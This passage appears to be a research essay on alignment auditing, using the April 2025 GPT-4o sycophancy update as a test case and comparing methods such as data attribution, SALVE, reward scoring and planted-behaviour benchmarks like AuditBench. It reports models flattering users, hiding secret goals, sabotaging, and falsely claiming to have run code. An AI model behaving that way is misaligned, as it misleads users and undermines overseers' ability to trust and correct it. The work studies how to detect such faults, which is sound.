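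The gradient-based methods usually start from a single test reply and tend to pick training examples with similar wording instead of similar meaning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by starting from a direction for the concept. It shows that ranking examples with a simple probe approximates this calculation and performs about as well, more than ten times faster. This supports using such probes on a dataset as large as ChatGPT's clicks, but a better ranking doesn't help when the sycophancy comes from all the examples at once.

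### Predicting the effects before training

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to predict what a model will learn from preference data before anyone trains on it. They run every response through a sparse autoencoder and compare how often each group of features appears in preferred and rejected responses. A group that appears more often in the preferred responses should become more common in the trained model's replies. They can make this comparison across the whole dataset or only on certain kinds of prompts.

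The researchers tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the preference dataset that Ai2 built for OLMo 3. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each feature group changed across the whole dataset, and 58% for particular kinds of prompt. The researchers also took their test prompts from Dolci, so these figures don't measure how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

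The most relevant finding is that after training, the model praised users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, whereas before it had replied neutrally. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's summary of the work, reports roughly neutral results on general sycophancy tests, so ordinary tests would have missed this change. Goodfire could trace the praise to a cluster of training pairs but couldn't fully remove it. The company chose which case studies to publish and is building these methods into a product it sells.

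Blank and colleagues used the same preference data and found a 20-point rise in giving in to objections, while Goodfire's general tests found no clear change. The models and tests differ, so the results can both be right. But the difference suggests that an auditor who scanned OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for sycophantic features might find a narrow pattern of praise and miss a broader change that no feature in the data represents.

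Before training HH, OpenAI could have scanned the user ratings and listed features of the responses that users rated up, which might have included praise, reassurance and offers to continue the conversation. As with diffing, the company wouldn't have needed to suspect sycophancy first, but someone would still have had to recognise that the listed features were a problem.

### Recovering a hidden trait as a prompt

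Another method, SALVE, may be better suited to traits that are spread thinly through a dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) uses it to look for the system prompt that would make an unmodified model most likely to write the data. SALVE first finds a sequence of vectors that works well in place of a system prompt, then has the model put those vectors into words. It builds the prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best fit the data.

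In the main test, a model instructed to love a certain animal wrote only sequences of numbers, in which a judge model would have found no sign of the animal. SALVE recovered a prompt that named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The best competing method did so in 7, and most of the others never did.

Hu and colleagues also used SALVE on real preference pairs, and it reliably recovered the hidden prompt, but they had selected those pairs because they fitted a known prompt. Blank and colleagues tried the same kind of selection on the pairs from the two Qwen models, using a prompt about yielding to social pressure. Training on the 25,000 best-fitting pairs increased sycophancy by less than 3 percentage points over training on a random 25,000. SALVE might therefore work poorly on the data where an auditor needs it most, though a run on the full OLMo 3 dataset would show whether it does.

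Even an accurately recovered prompt can be hard to interpret. When Blank and colleagues told OLMo 3 that it was extremely sycophantic and always agreed with the user, it gave in to objections only 0.8 points more often. Telling it that it yields to social pressure raised the rate by 16 points. For HH, an auditor should therefore run the recovered prompt on GG and measure sycophancy in the replies, instead of checking whether the prompt mentions flattery.

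### What the thumbs data might look like

Attribution would need some changes to work on the thumbs reward, because a click comes with no rejected response to subtract. An auditor could have the earlier checkpoint write a reply to the same prompt for comparison, and reverse the sign for a thumbs-down. Xiao and Aranguri note that nobody has tested their method on reinforcement learning from human feedback or supervised fine-tuning, and HH's training included both.

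The clicks would also have affected HH indirectly, through the reward used to train the model. The auditor can therefore rebuild only the thumbs reward without the top-ranked clicks and check whether it rewards agreement less, before repeating reinforcement learning.

To test whether thumbs data mattered more than other data, the auditor could rank all the training examples together. If thumbs data made up 20% of the examples but 60% of the top-ranked ones, it would be a likely cause. Xiao and Aranguri made a similar comparison among the 20 models that wrote the responses in OLMo 2's training data. Removing everything from the four most over-represented models reduced harmful compliance by up to 85%, more than removing the top-ranked pairs did. Comparing thumbs data, paid ratings and written examples would be less reliable, because scores might differ between formats for reasons unrelated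 to sycophancy.

What the auditor finds will depend on how the sycophancy is distributed among the clicks.

| Test | If it is concentrated in flattering replies | If it is spread thinly over millions of clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top-ranked clicks | Many are thumbs-ups for gushing or validating replies | They look much like a random sample |
| Remove the top 10% and retrain | Sycophancy falls much more than after random removal | Sycophancy falls about as little as after random removal |
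| Switch the labels of the top 10% | Sycophancy falls further | The effect is close to that of switching random labels |
| Retrain without the thumbs reward | Sycophancy falls | Sycophancy falls |

The thumbs data probably differ from OLMo 3's because a thumbs-up is a person's reaction to the text of a response, while the labels on the Qwen pairs depended only on which model had written each response. If users rewarded agreement, a judge model should be able to detect that agreement in the text, even if the preference was slight.

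Filtering the feedback data would still not remove a slight preference for agreement. Suppose, as an invented example, that users give a thumbs-up to 52% of replies that endorse their mistakes and 50% of replies that correct them. With 1,000 rated replies of each kind, chance would typically shift the difference by about 2.2 points, enough to hide the preference. With a million of each, chance would typically shift it by less than 0.1 points, and a reward model could learn the preference reliably. No individual click would look suspicious, and deleting the most flattering tenth of replies would leave many others that endorse mistakes.

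The auditor should therefore also compare thumbs-up rates across the whole dataset. A judge model would first label each reply to a user who was wrong as either agreeing with the user or correcting them. A clear difference between the thumbs-up rates of the two groups would identify the property responsible, which is the fourth level of the scale, without ranking individual examples. OpenAI could have done this in April 2025 with ratings it already had.

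A hidden effect like the one in OLMo 3 is also possible. If OpenAI collected clicks on several versions of GPT-4o and the most sycophantic version got the most thumbs-ups, training on the clicks would favour that version's habits in general. This effect would probably be much weaker than in OLMo 3. Suppose two versions agree with false beliefs 20% and 40% of the time, and the more sycophantic one produced 55% of the replies rated up and 45% of those rated down. The average rate is then 31% for the replies rated up and 29% for those rated down, and the logarithm of the ratio is 0.07, compared with about 3.1 for the two Qwen models.

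### Scoring replies with the reward models

OpenAI could examine the thumbs reward more directly by scoring replies with each reward model. The auditor starts with prompts in which users state false beliefs, present weak ideas or describe reckless plans. The checkpoint from before reinforcement learning generates many replies to each prompt, and a judge model sorts them by whether they go along with the user. The two groups should be about equally long and equally warm, so that a reward for friendliness isn't mistaken for a reward for agreement.

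Each reward model then scores every reply, which gives its reward gap. Reward models can use different scales, so the auditor should compare their contributions to the total:

contribution = weight × reward gap

The auditor does this for both GG's and HH's recipes. The pattern of results could distinguish between explanations that look identical in the finished model.

| Pattern | Explanation it supports |
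|---|---|
| The thumbs reward favours agreement and the primary reward favours correction | Users' approval worked against the primary reward, as OpenAI's account suggests |
| The thumbs reward is neutral, and the primary reward has a smaller weight in HH | The new reward diluted the primary one without favouring agreement itself |
| The primary reward favours correction less on recent conversations than on older ones | Fresher data weakened the primary reward |
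| The contributions are the same in GG and HH | The increase came from somewhere else, such as the fine-tuning examples |

Blank and colleagues' results suggest that measuring agreement in preference data isn't enough on its own. They found no overall preference for agreement in OLMo 3's data, but the model still became more sycophantic. They couldn't score replies with a separate reward model, because DPO doesn't use one. Researchers could train a reward model on the same pairs and see whether it gives higher scores to replies that wrongly give in. If it did, this test would have caught a problem that measuring agreement in the data missed.

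A reward model could also pass the check and still produce a sycophantic model. The mathematics linking the reward gap to sycophancy assumes that training reaches the best possible result on each prompt. Real training covers a limited set of prompts, and the model generalises from them to others. HH might have learned to be enthusiastic about users' code because users liked it, then responded to their delusions with the same enthusiasm even though the reward favoured caution there.

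Only an ablation can deal with that possibility, because it measures what the retrained model does. The OLMo 3 experiments also show that removing a whole source of data can work where filtering fails. When Blank and colleagues left out the pairs from the two Qwen models and trained only on those GPT-4.1 had helped to select, the model gave in 21% of the time, compared with 32% for the full dataset. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised the rate above 32%. Neither experiment required them to identify individual sycophantic examples.

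For HH, engineers would use the retraining runs already described, which remove the thumbs reward or replace it with a neutral signal. They could also reverse the clicks, which would keep the reward's weight but invert users' preferences. However, accuracy fell when Blank and colleagues reversed the Qwen labels, which suggests that reversing the clicks would damage the model in other ways. A gentler version would reverse only the clicks on replies that endorse or correct a user's mistake.

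## What success or failure on this case would show

Suppose an auditor obtained GG and HH, ran one of these procedures and concluded that training on user feedback had caused the flattery. This would agree with OpenAI's conclusion, but it would be weak evidence that the procedure works, because many people would have concluded the same without running it.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the case

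Researchers usually test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. HH's flattery arose by accident in a full commercial update to a product with hundreds of millions of users, and nobody, including OpenAI, disputes that it happened. An auditor could compare HH with a version released a month earlier. OpenAI also named a cause, which is unusual for a natural failure. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses model organisms partly because the ground truth about natural misalignment is often unknown and confounding variables are hard to control.

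The explanation used to judge a method's findings may be wrong, because OpenAI was tentative about the cause and published no ablation. Both checkpoints are private. The April update is also a single incident, and a method that diagnosed it correctly might fail on others.

The cause of the sycophancy has also been public since May 2025. Many auditing tools now use a language model to run the investigation, and if that model identifies its target as GPT-4o from April 2025, it can recall the cause instead of finding it.

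### How much a correct answer is worth

The value of a correct answer depends on how often a useless method would give it too. Let w be the probability that a working method names the official cause, and u the probability that a useless one does. For an observer who starts out 50% confident that the method works:

confidence after a success = w / (w + u)

confidence after a failure = (1 − w) / ((1 − w) + (1 − u))

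User feedback is the standard explanation for sycophancy, so even a useless method might produce that explanation 70% of the time. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Test | w | u | Confidence after a success | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April update, if user feedback really was the cause | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| April update, with a 20% chance that it wasn't | 74% | 70% | 51% | 46% |
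| Planted, unusual objective, one guess | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| Planted, unusual objective, ten guesses | 90% | 40% | 69% | 14% |

Even if the published cause is right, a success on the April update provides very little evidence that an auditing method works. About twelve successes in a row on independent incidents like this one would provide as much evidence as a single success on the planted objective. A failure is more informative, since a working method should seldom miss such an obvious answer.

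The second row includes the possibility that OpenAI's early assessment was wrong, with an assumed 10% chance that a working method would name user feedback as the cause when it wasn't. A working method would then sometimes correctly disagree with OpenAI, so the observer would learn little from either result.

An organiser could measure u with two trials instead of assuming a value. In the first, the same auditor would name a cause from a short description of the complaints, without access to either model. In the second, the auditor would name a cause from real results for an unrelated pair of models, relabelled as GG and HH. If the auditor blames user feedback as often in these trials as in the real audit, the method has not helped identify the cause.

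### Audits of planted behaviours

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers ran an auditing game in which they trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then had four teams try to discover the goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. With only four teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%, and nobody who has learned the answer can replay the game.

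AI agents can replay the auditing game because each run starts fresh. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42%. The agents depended heavily on interpretability tools and a search of the training data, the kind of access that only OpenAI had to HH. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may be too high.

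AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each one to have one of 14 behaviours and not to disclose it when asked. An agent questions the model, sometimes with an extra tool, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour is right. With chat access alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which has the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%.

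Ten guesses make a lucky hit much more likely, as the last row of the table shows. But the agent without the tool also gets ten, so the 22.5-point difference is still a fair measure of what the tool adds. An audit of HH needs the same comparison, because if an auditor names user feedback both with and without a crosscoder, the finding can't be credited to the crosscoder.

Two of the planted behaviours resemble HH's. The agent reliably detected flattery through ordinary chat. It detected deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs, but in 41 of 64 when it could read summaries of conversations generated by Petri, the automated auditing agent. Another model became drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for sycophancy, so they are apparently inclined to guess sycophancy, as people are.

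A method's success rate also depends on how researchers planted the behaviour. Some AuditBench models learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. On one group of document-trained models, the raw-text tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs. The hardest group learned from conversations and then received stronger training against confessing, and on that group no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. OpenAI did not deliberately teach HH to flatter, or teach it to hide the flattery, so HH belongs to neither group and none of these rates carries over directly.

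*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. The study examined 19 models with harmless planted quirks using the logit lens, which reads a model's unfinished predictions from its middle layers. The lens revealed the quirks better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A tool may therefore fail on a planted model because the training was crude. Narrow training also sometimes leaves traces in the activations that make a behaviour unrealistically easy to find.

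Planted audits can establish how often a method finds a known behaviour and whether one tool beats another. HH could test something they can't, which is whether the method works on a real update, where flattery comes mixed with better coding and fresher data and the earlier version was already sycophantic. Success on AuditBench means naming the behaviour, which ChatGPT's users did for HH within a day or two. The difficult question about HH is why the behaviour arose, and AuditBench doesn't test whether agents can answer that.

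### Natural faults with better evidence

Natural failures don't have to be poor test items. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a method on behaviours that other researchers had already found in open models. They trained a small random fraction of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour. A model in which the behaviour is already hidden should learn it faster than a model without it. They then divided the model's score after this limited training by its score when all the parameters could change.

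Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. With 5% of the parameters trainable, the ratio was 0.64 for that behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to elicit from the model. These controls make the result more convincing, since a method that found every behaviour in every model would be useless. An audit of HH should include controls too, such as a fault that nobody reported. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

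Sheshadri and colleagues also found a flaw they hadn't intended in their own models. An automated check of their transcripts showed that some models generated the user's next message after finishing their own reply. Nearly all the flagged transcripts came from models trained with one method, KTO. The researchers traced the fault to a bug in that method's data, where on average 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. After they corrected the data and retrained, the worst-affected model's rate on a targeted test fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

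That takes an unplanned fault to the fifth level, confirmation by ablation. The retraining experiments on OLMo 2 did much the same for harmful compliance. Both faults reached far fewer people than HH did, but they are better tests of whether a method can find a cause, because experiments established what their causes were. However, a misplaced user message is far easier to recognise than a slight preference for agreement spread over millions of clicks.

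### What each method could show on HH

| Method | Naming the behaviour | Tying it to the update | Identifying the training signal | Identifying the property responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | Weak support, since everyone now knows what to test | Good support, if both versions had the same system prompt | No support | No support |
| Comparing versions | Good support, if the auditor didn't know what to look for | Good support, under the same condition | No support without single-change checkpoints | No support |
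| Probes | Weak support, since the auditor chose the concept | Some support, if the scores are comparable | No support | No support |
| Data attribution and reward scoring | Weak support, since most versions start from a known behaviour | Some support, if the results differ between GG and HH | Good support, if the method could have pointed elsewhere | Possible support, but no published answer to check it against |

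The table omits the fifth level because every method requires a retraining run at that level. If OpenAI did one, the result would replace the postmortem as the answer key.

The second level is the fairest test of a method. Its answer is better established than the one for the training signal, and the early mistakes about the system prompt show that it was hard to guess. If a working method gets this right 90% of the time and a useless one gets it right half the time, a success raises confidence that the method works from 50% to 64%, which is a modest gain but more than the third level offers.

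Failures also differ in what they show. An outside test that found no flattery in HH would be a bad test, because ordinary users found plenty. A probe might miss the flattery because it measures another kind of sycophancy. If removing the top-ranked clicks made no difference, the ranking might be poor, or the sycophancy might be spread too thinly across the data to filter out, as it probably was in OLMo 3.

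### Scoring an auditor's answer

The organiser should score each level separately and give credit only for what the evidence supports. An auditor who shows that the new weights caused the flattery, but only guesses that user feedback was responsible, has reached the second level. To reach the third, the auditor should run the same procedure on an earlier GPT-4o update. If the auditor blames user feedback there too, even though sycophancy didn't rise, the answer about HH was only a default and not based on evidence specific to that update.

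Scoring should penalize wrong causes, or auditors will list every possibility. Under one simple rule, auditors divide 100 points among the candidate causes, including "none of these", and their score is the number of points they put on the right one. An auditor who spreads the points evenly over ten causes gets 10.

There is good evidence against blaming the system prompt alone, but the only evidence against blaming OpenAI's paid raters is an early assessment, so the organiser should mark the second answer as unresolved until someone has done the retraining. An auditor may also find a real fault that isn't in the answer key. For example, Ai2 reports that preference training made OLMo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. An auditor who reported this would be right, and the organiser should record it separately.

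An auditor who attributes the sycophancy to "several changes together" should get no credit without naming the changes and explaining how they combined. The phrase sounds like OpenAI's explanation, but it is true of almost any update.

One way to enforce this is to ask the auditor for predictions. In the earlier invented example, the version with neither change agrees with false beliefs 13.6% of the time, and the version with both does so 34.4% of the time. The auditor gets those two figures and predicts the rates for versions with only one of the changes. The error is the sum of the differences between the predicted and true rates.

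| Claim | Memory change only | Thumbs reward only | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thumbs reward did it alone | 13.6% | 34.4% | 20.8 points |
| The changes had an effect only in combination | 13.6% | 13.6% | 17.4 points |
| Each change raised the odds by the same factor | 22.3% | 22.3% | 0 |

The last two claims are both versions of "several changes together", but only one is right in this example. OpenAI's hedged wording fits either.

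### What OpenAI could still release

OpenAI could make the original case much stronger, assuming it kept the models and data. Some of this would be cheap:

- Replies from GG and HH to the same few thousand prompts, with memory off and the same system prompt. Outsiders could then test methods on the first two levels.
- The thumbs-up rate for replies that agreed with mistaken users, and the rate for replies that corrected them. These are two percentages and would expose nobody's conversations.
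- The weight of each reward signal in GG and HH, and how strongly each one favoured agreement.
- Sycophancy scores for the candidate versions that OpenAI trained and rejected.
- The result of retraining HH without the thumbs reward.

An auditing model could recall the cause from the postmortem, but it can't recall numbers that haven't been published. OpenAI could let vetted auditors examine the two versions and collect their predictions before publishing how far sycophancy fell without the thumbs reward. Publishing everything at once would rule out this test. Predicting the size of the drop would be stronger evidence for a method than naming user feedback as the cause, which could be a guess.

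OpenAI has since published evidence of this kind about a less serious fault. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

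The researchers then took a model's replies to the same task during reinforcement learning and compared the rewards of those that mentioned the creatures with the rewards of those that didn't. This is essentially the reward gap, measured for mentions of the creatures instead of agreement. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for replies that mentioned the creatures. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the setting where OpenAI rewarded it.

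This is stronger causal evidence than either sycophancy postmortem contains. It identifies a particular reward and measures the property responsible, which puts it at the fourth level of the scale. But OpenAI gave neither the number of datasets nor the size of the preference, and it reported no separate ablation. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later drop in goblin mentions wouldn't show which step had worked. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but that only shows that many of them came from that personality.

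Mentions of goblins are easier to investigate than flattery because a word search can count them. But if OpenAI still has the replies from HH's training and the reward model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it could publish the equivalent figure for flattery in April 2025.

### Rebuilding the incident on an open model

Outside researchers could rebuild the incident on OLMo 3 without waiting for OpenAI, since Ai2 publishes the model's whole training pipeline. Leon Bergen, a researcher at Goodfire, told Ai2 that this access let his team change one component and measure the effect against the official checkpoints, without guessing which part of training was responsible.

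The rebuild would start from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning and have three switches. The first sets a primary reward for honest, correct answers at full or half weight. The second adds a reward trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, ideally from people rating replies to their own prompts. Simulated users would be cheaper, but researchers would have to choose how much those users like agreement. The third adds training conversations that contain saved facts about the user. The switches give eight training recipes, including one with none of the suspected causes.

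The organisers should train each recipe several times with different random seeds, switching off one ingredient at a time, and measure sycophancy. They would then know the cause before any auditor started. If the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had no effect, they would have to change the design, but they would also learn something about how plausible OpenAI's explanation is.

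Some versions should be sycophantic for an unrelated reason, so that blaming one of the three switches is sometimes wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* offers one way to do this. In its training examples, the model confirms only users' correct answers, and the test is whether it then also confirms wrong ones. An auditor who searched that data for bad examples would find none.

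The organisers should also check that their training hasn't damaged the models. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing each test model with its starting model on general knowledge and chat quality, and checking whether its written reasoning or activations reveal the training. If every version trained with the thumbs reward also lost fluency, an auditor could detect the reward from the loss of fluency.

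Auditors would then receive unlabelled versions and state the position of all three switches for each. If there were 24 versions, each with a recipe drawn at random from the eight, guessing would give three fully correct answers on average, with less than a 1% chance of eight or more. Auditors would also receive the versions with an unrelated cause, which would be scored separately.

Auditors should also get versions with no fault, including some with a harmless change such as newer data. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Two benign models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate, because an auditor who wrongly flags half of all benign models would still clear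 both a quarter of the time. If an auditor cleared 20 out of 20 fault-free versions, the true false-alarm rate would probably be below 14%.

Different teams should get different access to the same versions. One might have only a chat window, another the weights, and a third the training data and reward models as well. The organisers could then see how much each kind of access improves the answers, which a company or regulator would need to know before deciding what access to give auditors.

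A successful rebuild with a small open model and a few thousand raters would show how often each method finds the right cause (w) and how often it attributes the sycophancy to user feedback when something else was responsible (u). Both rates are needed to interpret the same method's result on HH. The rebuild wouldn't prove what happened inside OpenAI, since its model and raters would differ from ChatGPT and its users.
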